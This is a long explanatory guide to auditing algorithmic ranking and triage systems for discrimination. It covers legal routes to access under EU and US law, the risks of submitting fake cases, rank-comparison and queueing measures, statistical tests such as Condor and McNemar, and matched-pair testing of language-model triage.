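Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to data that is already public on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. X had done this partly through terms of service that banned scraping, the same kind of term it had invoked against CCDH in California.

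The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that the first round varied widely. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings, while Facebook's appears to have relied mostly on documents. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because it lacked the necessary experts.

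The DSA does not help someone who wants to audit a hospital or police system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes the services the DSA regulates as intermediaries, such as social media, search engines, hosting providers and marketplaces. These businesses carry or organise material that other people supply, whereas a triage tool ranks a hospital's own patients for its own staff. Even a tool that every hospital in the EU used would fall outside Article 40, because it is not an online platform or a search engine.

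### A fake user and a fake case

Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every invented profile that the person was not real, so that employers and job seekers could ignore it. An auditor who began a test call to an emergency service with the same statement would learn nothing about how the service ranks emergencies, and leaving the statement out could be a crime.

In California, knowingly making a false emergency report to a public agency is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail, and the caller may have to pay for the emergency response. Falsely reporting a crime is a separate offence. In Germany, knowingly misusing emergency calls carries up to a year in prison, and falsely reporting a crime to the authorities carries up to three years. These offences depend on whether the caller knew the report was false, so an auditor who makes a false report to test for discrimination has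 no obvious defence.

Submitting an invented benefit claim is also legally risky. US federal law punishes people who knowingly make a false statement that matters to a federal agency's decision, even if they never receive any money. States have their own laws on false claims.

The operator could also sue, and might have a better case than X. When the court dismissed X's claim, it discussed a case in which activists infiltrated Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, and secretly recorded its staff. A jury made the activists pay some of the organisation's costs, and an appeals court upheld the award because the activists had caused those costs whether or not they published the recordings. A hospital that called in a surgeon for an invented patient could argue that it too had lost money before the auditor published anything.

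The main reason to treat fake cases differently from fake users is that a fake case can delay help for a real one. Labelled test cases could work if the operator agreed to them in advance and removed them before anyone responded, but the auditor would then need the operator's cooperation. Without that cooperation, an outsider can lawfully test a product that the public can use, or ask for records.

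### Asking a public body or its supplier

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request records from public bodies without first showing that anything is wrong. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law covering its agencies and local police. EU countries have their own laws. These laws usually don't cover private hospitals or software companies, although a public customer may hold copies of their contracts and reports.

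These laws generally cover records that already exist, and the US act does not require an agency to create new ones. A welfare office that overwrites its ranked list every week may have no earlier lists to hand over. An auditor who wants a year of rankings may need to request each list before the office overwrites it.

Two exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act matter most for ranking systems. Exemption 7(E) lets an agency withhold law-enforcement techniques, and also guidelines if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use by ruling that a company need not show substantial competitive harm from disclosure.

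Public bodies in other countries have similar grounds for refusal, and Sweden's social insurance agency refused to explain to journalists how it chose parents for investigation. Persistent requests sometimes succeed, as they did in Rotterdam. A request for the formula is the easiest to refuse. An auditor may get further by asking how many people the agency selected, what it found, which inputs it considered and how it tested the system, because these records reveal much less about how to avoid selection.

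Trade secret law restricts access to documents more than it restricts testing. An EU directive of 2016 allows people to discover a trade secret by observing or testing a product that is available to the public, unless they have a valid duty not to. US federal law likewise does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. An auditor can therefore try to work out how a publicly available health chatbot ranks symptoms, subject to its terms of service. A nurse who passes on a supplier's confidential manual has much less protection.

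### What people can ask about their own scores

Someone who was ranked may be able to get information that a journalist can't. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy, even if they don't know that a system scored them. A patients' group could ask a few hundred volunteers to make these requests and pool the answers, as auditors of platforms have done with watch histories. But national law can restrict this right for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting social security.

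The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency can therefore argue that the right does not apply because its software only advises the staff who make the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice weakened the argument that a score is not itself a decision in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left banks to decide whether to lend. The court ruled that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the score was calculated.

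By the same reasoning, a triage tool might count as the decision-maker if nurses almost always followed it. The share of recommendations that nurses override would then matter legally as well as statistically. Amsterdam would have had a better defence for Smart Check, because its staff reviewed flagged applications before anyone decided on them. The court has not ruled on a triage system, and it is also uncertain whether the effect of being chosen for investigation is serious enough to count.

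In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula alone would not be enough. An acceptable explanation might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

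That is close to what an auditor learns from a matched pair. If the welfare office told the cleaner that steady wages would have lowered her score from 0.71 to 0.40, she would have the result of a test that no outsider could run. But the result would cover only her case, and the office would have run the test itself.

The credit agency in the Austrian case also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides whether the person may see it. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

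A separate EU directive applies to police work on crime instead of the GDPR. It also gives people a right of access, but without the same express right to information about the logic. Police can limit access to protect an investigation. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR right, but its federal health-privacy rules let patients obtain their medical records, which often include the triage level they received.

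### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is the first law considered here that covers triage by name. Its Annex III lists uses of AI that count as high-risk and bring extra duties for suppliers and users.

| Use of the system | Status under the AI Act | Entry in the EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls or emergency patients | High-risk | Public |
| Deciding who can receive, keep or must repay public benefits | High-risk | Public |
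| Choosing benefit claims to investigate | Arguably high-risk | Public, if high-risk |
| Police assessment of who may become a victim of crime | High-risk | Closed to the public |
| Ranking software flaws for repair | Not listed as such | None required |
| Work exclusively for national security | Outside the Act | None |

An agency might argue that software for choosing whom to investigate does not evaluate eligibility, since staff do that afterwards. The opposing argument is that the agency investigates to find out whether someone is eligible, so choosing whom to investigate is part of the evaluation.

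Some scoring systems may fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people from the legal definition of AI. A hospital that adds fixed points for age and blood pressure might therefore have fewer duties than one whose software learned the same weights from data, even if both rank patients in the same order. A supplier can also claim an exemption for a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

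The Act gives journalists and researchers no general right to inspect a system. Article 77 gives public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documents. If the documents don't show whether a violation has occurred, such an authority can ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, to organise a technical test. This test could provide the query access that outsiders lack. Outsiders can try to start the process by complaining to the regulator under Article 85, as any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may do.

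Under Article 86, people who believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a hospital could not avoid it just because a nurse had approved the recommended level. EU or national law can create exceptions.

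The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposed delay covered the duties to prepare documents but not Articles 77 and 86, so an authority could have the right to request documents before a supplier had to write them. Auditors should check the current version of Article 113, which sets the dates, before relying on any of these duties.

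The original text of the EU AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before August 2026 until their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and public authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by August 2030. Someone auditing a long-established welfare or police system may therefore have to rely on data protection and freedom-of-information law for several more years.

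### The argument that disclosure helps people game the system

Operators often defend secrecy by arguing that people who know how a system ranks cases will change what they report. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), Kim describes this as one of three main objections to openness, along with trade secrets and the privacy of personal data. Kim was replying to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), in which Kroll and colleagues called transparency a naive solution and preferred technical tools that can confirm that a system follows certain rules while keeping its criteria secret.

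The concern is reasonable when an input is easy to fake and hard to check. If patients learned that chest pain moved them up the queue, some with sprained ankles might report it, and people having heart attacks would wait longer. A dishonest claimant who knew that irregular wages raised the score could report the same amount every month. Attackers who knew which software flaws a company left unrepaired could target those.

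Keeping a model's inputs secret does little to prevent gaming when people can't change those inputs. People can't alter their age after learning that Rotterdam's model used it, and they would find it hard to rewrite a city's own records of their earlier benefits. Secrecy about such inputs can also hide discrimination, so a refusal to name any input needs more justification than a refusal to publish exact thresholds.

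Kim replies that an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the decision process. The technical tools that Kroll and colleagues recommend can't replace this comparison, because bias often comes from the data or from society rather than the code. A model might follow its rules and still send investigators mostly to women, for example because past investigators mostly investigated women.

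The reply is most convincing for outcome records. If a city publishes how many women and men it investigated and how often it found errors, a dishonest claimant learns almost nothing about how to avoid selection. Query access is riskier because someone who can submit unlimited cases can keep changing an invented claim until its score falls below the cut-off, then use the same answers in a real one. An operator could reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries, testing a retired version, or allowing only a vetted auditor to see individual scores. All three would make the audit less informative. For example, fewer queries make small differences harder to detect, and a retired model may not behave like the current one.

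## Measuring a difference between two priority lists

An auditor may have two priority lists of the same cases, such as the software's and the nurses', or the lists from before and after an update. The common measures of how much two lists differ mostly suit search results, where a page that falls from third place to fourth loses some of its readers. They suit queues less well, because someone who falls one place in a queue may get no help at all.

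### One swap and five measures

Suppose ten people, A to J, are waiting in that order and staff can help the first three. A second list is the same except that C and D are swapped, so staff help D instead of C.

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of cases. If two lists of n cases put s pairs in the same order and o pairs in the opposite order, then

τ = (s − o) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical lists and −1 for exactly opposite lists. Suppose ten people are ranked for help that only the top three receive, and a second list swaps the third and fourth people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and the swap reverses only one of them, so τ = (44 − 1)/45 = 43/45, or about 0.96. An auditor who reported this as near-perfect agreement would overlook that one of the three people due for help did not get it.

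Top-k overlap is the number of cases that appear in the first k places of both lists, divided by k. Here it is 2/3. It ignores the order within the top k, which is reasonable for a welfare office that checks all of its top 100 claims, but not for an emergency department where the third patient waits longer than the first.

Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps at every depth and gives more weight to the top:

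RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A_d

A_d is the overlap between the first d places of the two lists, and the sum runs over every depth d. The auditor chooses p, a number between 0 and 1 that can represent the chance that a reader goes on from one result to the next. No value of p describes staff who always take exactly three cases.

The table compares the swap with two changes that make no difference to who gets help.

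| Change to the list | Top-three overlap | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) | Different people helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D swap places | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Yes |
| I and J swap places | 1 | 0.96 | 0.995 | No |
| D to J appear in reverse order | 1 | 0.07 | 0.89 | No |

Kendall's tau is the same for both swaps. By both tau and rank-biased overlap, reversing the last seven places is also a bigger change than the swap that leaves C without help.

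To compare groups, an auditor can calculate selection rates, the share of each group's members who are above the cut-off. Suppose A, C, F, H and I are women and the others are men. In the original list, staff help two of the five women (40 percent) and one of the five men (20 percent). Swapping C and D reverses these rates. If C and D had both been women, the rates would have stayed the same even though one woman had replaced another. Selection rates also don't measure whether staff helped the people who needed it most, which an auditor can judge only from outcome records.

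Exposure gives each place a weight and averages the weights of a group's members:

exposure of group g = (1/n_g) × Σ v(rᵢ)

where n_g is the size of the group, rᵢ is the place of member i and v(r) is the weight of place r. A common weight for search results is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 0.50 for third place and 0.43 for fourth. By this measure C loses 14 percent of her exposure, when in fact she loses all of her help. If the auditor instead gives the first three places a weight of 1 and the rest 0, a group's exposure is simply its selection rate.

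The right measure depends on how far down the list staff get. If they always take the top k cases, the auditor should use top-k overlap and selection rates at k. If staffing varies, the auditor should repeat the calculation for each k that occurs in practice. If staff eventually see everyone, the auditor should compare how long people wait under each list.

Measures that depend on the cut-off often rest on a few cases, so chance affects them more. If an office selects 10 percent of claimants at random, there is a 12 percent chance that it will select nobody from a group of 20. The four-fifths rule, a common US test, flags any group whose selection rate is less than 80 percent of another group's, so it would flag this group if nobody in it were selected. With 20,000 people in each of two groups, selection rates of 9 and 10 percent would pass the rule, although chance would produce a gap that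 large less than once in a thousand times. For this reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends replacing fixed limits with statistical tests that account for group size. An auditor can also combine several weeks of lists to get more cases, if the system has not changed over that period.

### The same score in a quiet week and a busy one

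When a system uses a fixed threshold t, it selects a case if its score f(x) ≥ t. Other cases don't affect the decision, so an auditor who can query f and knows t can predict it. When the cut-off depends on staffing, the auditor also needs the other cases' live inputs or scores.

The hypothetical cleaner's benefit claim scored 0.71 and ranked 112th out of 1,000, so about 11 percent of claims scored higher. Staff check the 100 highest-scoring claims each week. In a quiet week with 800 claims and the same mix, about 89 would score higher than hers, so staff would open her file. In a busy week with 1,200 claims, about 133 would score higher, so staff would not open it.

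Missing live inputs cause more trouble for an audit of a ranking than for an audit of yes/no decisions. If an auditor invents 1,000 claims that are slightly riskier than real ones, the software's yes/no answer for each claim is still correct, but every rank may be wrong.

In hospitals, other patients mostly affect how long someone waits. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist to read first. It assumes that the software catches 95 percent of diseased patients and wrongly flags 11 percent of the others. With one radiologist and scans that take an average of ten minutes to read, it estimates that the software saves a diseased patient about 2 minutes when scans fill 30 percent of the radiologist's time, and about an hour when they fill 80 percent. The hour must be too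 high, because the paper's formula gives an average wait of only 40 minutes without the software. The formula implies savings of about 3 and 36 minutes. The software is equally accurate in both settings, so an auditor could not work out the time saved from its accuracy alone.

A faster reading for flagged patients means a longer wait for others. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use a standard formula for the average wait in priority class k when radiologists finish the scan they are reading before they start another. In simplified form it is

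Wₖ = W₀ / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ))

where W₀ is the average time left on the current scan when a new one arrives, and σₖ is the share of the radiologist's time that goes to class k and all more urgent classes. Take ten-minute scans that fill 80 percent of the radiologist's time, which makes W₀ 8 minutes if reading times follow the usual exponential pattern. Without flagging, everyone waits 8/0.2 = 40 minutes on average. If flagged scans use 20 percent of the radiologist's time, an unflagged patient waits 8/(0.8 × 0.2) = 50 minutes. If they use 50 percent, the wait is 80 minutes.

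Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated a tool that flagged blocked arteries in the brain but not subdural haemorrhage, a bleed that can also be urgent. In a moderately busy clinic, the tool delayed patients with this bleed by less than about 15 minutes on average at the setting that most helped patients with blocked arteries. At settings with more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. An auditor who tested only the software would not find this harm, because these patients have no blocked artery and the software is correct not to flag them.

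If the two claims in a matched pair score differently, an auditor can tell which claimant is more exposed to investigation, even without knowing who else is waiting. This is because staff who follow the ranking will never check the lower-scoring claim and skip the higher-scoring one in the same week.

To learn how often the difference matters, the auditor needs each week's cut-off, the lowest score that staff reached. Suppose a man with the cleaner's exact circumstances would score 0.66 instead of 0.71. His sex would change the outcome only in weeks when the cut-off fell between those two scores. If that happened in 13 of the past 52 weeks, the difference would have mattered in a quarter of them. Without the cut-offs, the auditor can't tell whether it mattered every week, some weeks or never. An operator could release these 52 numbers without revealing anyone's claim.

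An auditor can calculate an upper limit on the average wait for flagged scans without knowing how many unflagged patients there are. If radiologists interrupt other work to read flagged scans, as Thompson and colleagues assume, unflagged scans don't delay flagged ones. If each scan takes ten minutes to read and flagged scans fill at most 20 percent of the radiologist's time, the average wait for a flagged scan is at most 2.5 minutes. If the radiologist finishes the current scan first, it is at most 12.5 minutes. The average wait for unflagged patients has no such limit and grows indefinitely as the clinic nears full capacity.

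### Testing an observed ranking with Condor

An auditor with observation-only access may find that women rank lower than men but not know whether a legitimate feature, such as experience, explains it. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, developed a method called Condor for this problem. The auditor needs three things about each person: their place in the ranking (R), the legitimate features (X) and the protected attribute (Z). Condor tests the hypothesis

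Z ⫫ R | X

which means that Z carries no further information about R for someone who already knows X. It works in five steps.

1. Condor compares every pair of people and records how similar they are in X, in Z and in rank. This produces three tables, K_X, K_Z and K_R, each with a row and a column for every person.
2. It removes from K_Z and K_R whatever the legitimate features can predict. To do so, it calculates M = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹, where n is the number of people, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant, and multiplies both tables by M on each side.
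3. It turns the remaining similarities into distances and centres them, so that only relative distances count.
4. It calculates how closely the distances in Z match the distances in rank. The result is a score from 0 to 1, and it can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones.
5. It checks whether chance could explain the score. A model learns to predict Z from X, and Condor uses it to draw 1,000 invented sets of protected attributes that have no further link to the ranking. The p-value is the share of these sets that score at least as high as the real one.

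If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the auditor concludes that the protected attribute is still related to the order. A second test checks whether Z and R are related before Condor accounts for X. Ferrara and colleagues call the influence direct if the relationship remains after Condor accounts for X, and indirect if it disappears, because the influence then works through the legitimate features.

The researchers first tried Condor on 1,000 invented people, for whom they could control how much the protected attribute affected the ranking. Condor generally detected an effect when there was one and found nothing when there was not. Two of the three older methods gave more false alarms. (The paper describes one extreme setting in this test in two contradictory ways, so the results for that setting are hard to interpret.)

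Next, the researchers used real data on US criminal defendants and on adults' incomes, but created their own rankings by mixing a score based on legitimate features with one based on protected attributes. When they replaced the protected attribute with random numbers, Condor correctly found no influence, while two older methods wrongly reported one. But in the defendants' data, Condor also found no influence when the protected attribute's score had less than half the weight. The researchers call this result correct, even though they had built an influence into the ranking. That influence may have been too weak to change the order much. An auditor therefore can't rule out a modest direct effect when Condor reports no influence.

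The third test used an existing column in each of five real datasets as the ranking. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race had a direct influence in the income data. The ranking column in that dataset records whether someone earned more than $50,000, so the result means that race was related to income after Condor accounted for 12 other features. It does not show that any software used race. Nobody knew the right answer in this test either, so it can't show how accurate Condor is on a real company's or agency's rankings.

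Condor's conclusions about direct influence also assume that only X and Z affect the ranking. Suppose a hospital ranks patients partly by blood oxygen, and the auditor has their ages and main complaints but not their oxygen readings. If older patients tend to have lower oxygen than younger ones with the same complaint, they will rank higher, and Condor may report that age directly influenced the order. None of the three tests omitted a legitimate feature from Condor's input, so the size of this error is unknown.

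An auditor can make the opposite mistake by treating a stand-in for a protected attribute as legitimate. If a welfare system ranks people by language and the auditor includes language in X, Condor removes that effect and may report only an indirect influence of ethnic origin. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes another way to look for such stand-ins. The auditor alters the data until the other features no longer reveal the protected attribute, runs the model again and measures how much accuracy it loses. This requires both query access and the true outcomes.

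Condor uses the whole order, so an auditor who cares about a cut-off should also run the test on a list that records only whether each person ranked above the cut-off. Few outsiders will have the data for either test, because an agency that hands over a ranked list is unlikely to include everyone's income, health or earlier claims.

### Explaining an imitation of Amazon's ranking

When auditors can't query a system, they can train a surrogate model to imitate its observed results and then study the surrogate. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes how journalists did this with Amazon's product search.

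In January 2021 the journalists ran 11,342 popular searches and kept the 3,492 that showed at least one of Amazon's own or exclusive brands on the first page. These brands made up 5.8 percent of the products but took first place in 19.5 percent of the searches. To check whether popularity or quality could explain this, the journalists paired the first and second unsponsored results on a page, for a total of 1,415 pairs. They then trained a model to predict which product came first from seven features, including star ratings, numbers of reviews, whether Amazon sold the product, whether the brand was Amazon's and, as a control, a random number.

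The model was right about 73.2 percent of the pairs. When the journalists removed the Amazon-brand feature and retrained it, accuracy fell to 63.5 percent. Without the number of reviews, accuracy was 69.9 percent. Removing the random number lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which gives a rough noise floor, and removing "sold by Amazon" lowered it by only 0.8.

Amazon denied that it favoured its own brands in search. The Markup acknowledged that Amazon probably also used information it lacked, such as return rates, clicks and sales. The journalists left out price because package sizes varied.

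Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the exercise with five different imitations, which were about equally accurate, at 69 to 72 percent. They explained each with SHAP, a popular method that changes a model's inputs and measures how its output responds. Amazon's brand was the most important feature in all five, but the order of the other features depended on the imitation. Two models can make similar predictions for different reasons, and neither model's reasons need be Amazon's. A company could therefore dispute an audit by producing an equally accurate imitation with a more convenient explanation. (Rawal and colleagues write that The Markup also used SHAP, but The Markup describes removing features and retraining, so its published figures may not vary in the same way.)

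Their alternative, also called Rule of Thumb, estimates the observed result C(x) directly:

C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

Here fⱼ(xⱼ) is the contribution of feature j's value, G is the best guess without any features, and F turns the total into a probability. During training, the method hides features at random so that the estimate works as well as possible with any subset of them. A feature is important if learning its value would greatly change the prediction. The method needs no queries or separate imitation.

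On the Amazon data, it again put Amazon's brand first, but also found "sold by Amazon" important. The Markup had already reported that "sold by Amazon" alone could predict the top product in 61.5 percent of pairs, more than any other single feature except the brand, although Rawal and colleagues say that the earlier analysis had missed its importance. Removing "sold by Amazon" probably made little difference because other features carried much of the same information.

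Rule of Thumb avoids choosing between imitations, but it still shows only which features predict the ranking. If Amazon ranked products by sales and its own brands sold well, the brand would look important even if Amazon's software never used it.

Other evidence makes that explanation less likely. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, used data from shoppers' browsers and also found that Amazon's brands ranked above similar products, though it could compare products only on observable characteristics. Waldfogel (2024) examined more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. In October 2023, when Amazon was under growing pressure from competition regulators, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell by more than ten places, while the positions of other major brands did not change. Differences in quality or sales would not easily explain such a sudden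 drop across sites around the world.

About three-quarters of that drop came from which products Amazon included in the results, and the rest came from their order. An auditor who compared only the order of the displayed products would have missed most of the drop. The same could happen in an audit of a welfare office if the software removed some claims before ranking the others.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

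Auditors often have names but no record of sex or ethnic origin, so they guess, as the researchers who audited LinkedIn did from first names. If the errors are unrelated to people's places in the ranking, they make a gap between two groups look smaller. Suppose a share v₁ of the people whom the auditor labels as women are women, and a share v₂ of those labelled as men are men. Then

measured gap = (v₁ + v₂ − 1) × true gap

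If both shares are 95 percent, a true gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates looks like 9. If both are 80 percent, it looks like 6. An auditor who knows the error rates, for example from a sample of people who have stated their sex, can work backward to the true gap. The formula applies to a difference with a direction, such as women's rate minus men's, but not to a measure like LinkedIn's, which records only the worse-off group.

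Small minorities are harder to study when group membership has to be inferred. Suppose 50 people in a list of 1,000 belong to a minority, and a method based on surnames recognises 45 of them but also mislabels 5 percent of everyone else, or about 48 people. More than half of the people it labels as minority members would be mislabelled, and a true gap of 10 points between the groups would be measured as about 5.

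Errors in guessing people's groups can create a gap where there is none if the errors are related to rank. Imagine 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with 100 selected from each group. The auditor mistakes 100 of the women for men because their names are unfamiliar, and the system selects none of those 100. The auditor therefore counts 100 selected out of 900 women, or 11.1 percent, and 100 out of 1,100 men, or 9.1 percent. More data would not remove this error. If the operator already records the attribute, the auditor should ask for the number of people in each group above and below the cut-off rather than guess each person's group.

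## Submitting matched test cases to a triage system

An auditor who can query the system writes both cases in each matched pair, and so doesn't have to guess anyone's sex or ethnic origin from a name. Most recent tests of this kind have used large language models, the software behind chatbots. The model takes a short description of a patient and returns a triage level.

### What a change of level means

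These tests mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that Sax and colleagues evaluated. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The Emergency Nurses Association has maintained the index since 2019.

| Level | Patients who belong there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Need immediate life-saving treatment |
| 2 | At high risk, confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, and likely to need two or more resources |
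| 4 | Stable, and likely to need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, and likely to need none |

A resource is a type of test or treatment, such as blood tests, X-rays or fluids through a drip, but not tablets or simple wound care. The lower three levels therefore depend mainly on how much work a patient is likely to need. Averaging the levels gives a move from 4 to 5 the same weight as a move from 2 to 3, although the first may mean one fewer X-ray and the second may leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room.

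If y₀ is the level of the original case and y₁ is the level after the auditor changes one detail, the shift is

Δ = y₁ − y₀

A move from level 2 to level 3 gives Δ = +1, so a positive value means under-triage compared with the original. Over many pairs, an auditor can report:

- the any-shift rate, the share of pairs with Δ ≠ 0
- the under-triage shift rate, the share with Δ > 0
- the over-triage shift rate, the share with Δ < 0
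- the mean shift, the average of Δ, in which moves in opposite directions cancel out

These names assume that the original level was right. If it was too urgent, a positive shift corrects a mistake.

### The procedure

1. Choose the base cases, from a training handbook or from hospital records without names. Include borderline patients, because a change of one word is unlikely to move someone in cardiac arrest. Leave out patients for whom the detail matters medically. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, compared men and women in 9,346 pairs and excluded 22 cases, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints.
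2. Fix a reference standard. The auditor can see without one that two versions got different levels, but not which level was wrong. A nurse's level is a weak standard by itself, since Sax and colleagues found that nurses using the index picked out only 66 percent of critically ill patients.
3. Change one detail. Also prepare a neutral version, with a change of about the same length that should not matter, such as a reworded sentence.
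4. Submit every version several times to find the noise floor. Use the same service for all versions and mix their order, because a company may update its model partway through.
5. Count the pairs that moved to a less urgent level and those that moved to a more urgent one.
6. Test whether chance could explain the difference between the two counts.

Conventional scoring software normally gives the same score whenever it receives the same inputs, so step 4 takes little time. Language models often don't.

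### How often the answer changes by itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Although nothing changed between runs, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7 percent of decisions on average. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with addictive drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, so an auditor can't assume that one model's noise floor (its rate of disagreement between identical runs) applies to another.

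Turning off the randomness in a model's answers makes them more consistent, but doesn't always remove the variation. With this setting, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer every time a case was repeated. A model accessed through a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. If a hospital's product leaves the randomness on, testing with it off also means testing a different system from the one used with patients.

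It might seem that an auditor could subtract the noise floor from the any-shift rate and treat the rest as the effect of the changed detail. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected rate of disagreement between two versions is

d = ½(f₀ + f₁) + δ²

where f₀ and f₁ are the noise floors of the two versions and δ is the difference that the detail makes to the chance of a "yes". Suppose a model rates a borderline man urgent 30 percent of the time. Two runs of his case will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Now suppose that it rates an identical woman urgent only 20 percent of the time. The man's and the woman's results will disagree 38 percent of the time, which is less than the man's case disagrees with itself. The woman is clearly worse off, but an auditor who compared 38 with 42 would find nothing.

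The direction of changes in triage level is more informative than how often the level changes. Young and Matthews built test cases from a Boston hospital's records and added invented first names. When they changed the patient's sex and name, DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models they tested, gave a different level in 12.0 percent of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When they removed name, age and sex from both versions, which should have made the two texts identical, the levels still differed in 11.9 percent of pairs, but women and men got the less urgent level equally often.

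This also casts doubt on part of the study. Young and Matthews treated any rate above 5 percent as more than chance, but they submitted unchanged cases twice to only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 levels. That threshold was far too low for DeepSeek. Another model, Nemotron-3-Super, changed its answer in 43.8 percent of pairs with the patient's details and 63.5 percent without them, so its high rate is poor evidence that it responds to sex.

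Repeating unchanged cases is not a sufficient control, because a language model may respond to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent when they only reworded a sentence. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, using 24 combinations of change, question and model. The effect was larger than the noise between repeated runs in 14 combinations, but only 2 of those remained significant when the researchers compared them with rewording.

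The neutral change has to alter about as much text as the change being tested. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, rewording 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of answers, and rewording 60 percent changed 14 percent. Rewording can also alter the medical meaning by accident, which makes a real effect harder to detect. So even if changing a detail affects no more answers than rewording does, the detail may still have an effect.

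### A test with 500 pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs that differ only in the patient's sex. When "man" becomes "woman", 30 cases move down to a less urgent level and 14 move up to a more urgent one, each by one level. The other 456 stay where they were. The any-shift rate is 44/500, or 8.8 percent, and the mean shift is

(30 − 14)/500 = +0.032 levels

On balance, about 3 in every 100 women get a less urgent level than an identical man.

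The exact McNemar test ignores the 456 pairs that didn't move. If sex made no difference, each of the other 44 would be as likely to move one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14, in either direction, is

p = 2 × Σ C(44, k)/2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.023, with k running from 30 to 44

where C(44, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 44. By the usual standard of 0.05, the auditor has found a difference.

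Suppose the auditor resubmits the 500 original cases unchanged and 44 of them get a different level. The noise floor is then also 8.8 percent, so the auditor can no longer report that sex changed the level of 44 patients, or name any patient it affected. But the p-value is still 0.023, because noise alone should push as many cases up as down, so the auditor can still report evidence of a small average disadvantage for women. If the split had been 22 to 22 with the same noise floor, the auditor would have had no evidence of any effect.

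Noise does make a difference harder to detect. In each row of this table, the mean shift is the same +0.032 levels.

| Pairs that moved | Less urgent | More urgent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 44 | 30 | 14 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 0.13 |

An auditor needs more cases when the system is noisy. Running each version of a case ten times and comparing the average levels also helps, but ten runs of one patient still count as one patient in the test. An audit with five or fewer pairs can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, because even five pairs that all move the same way give a p-value of 0.06.

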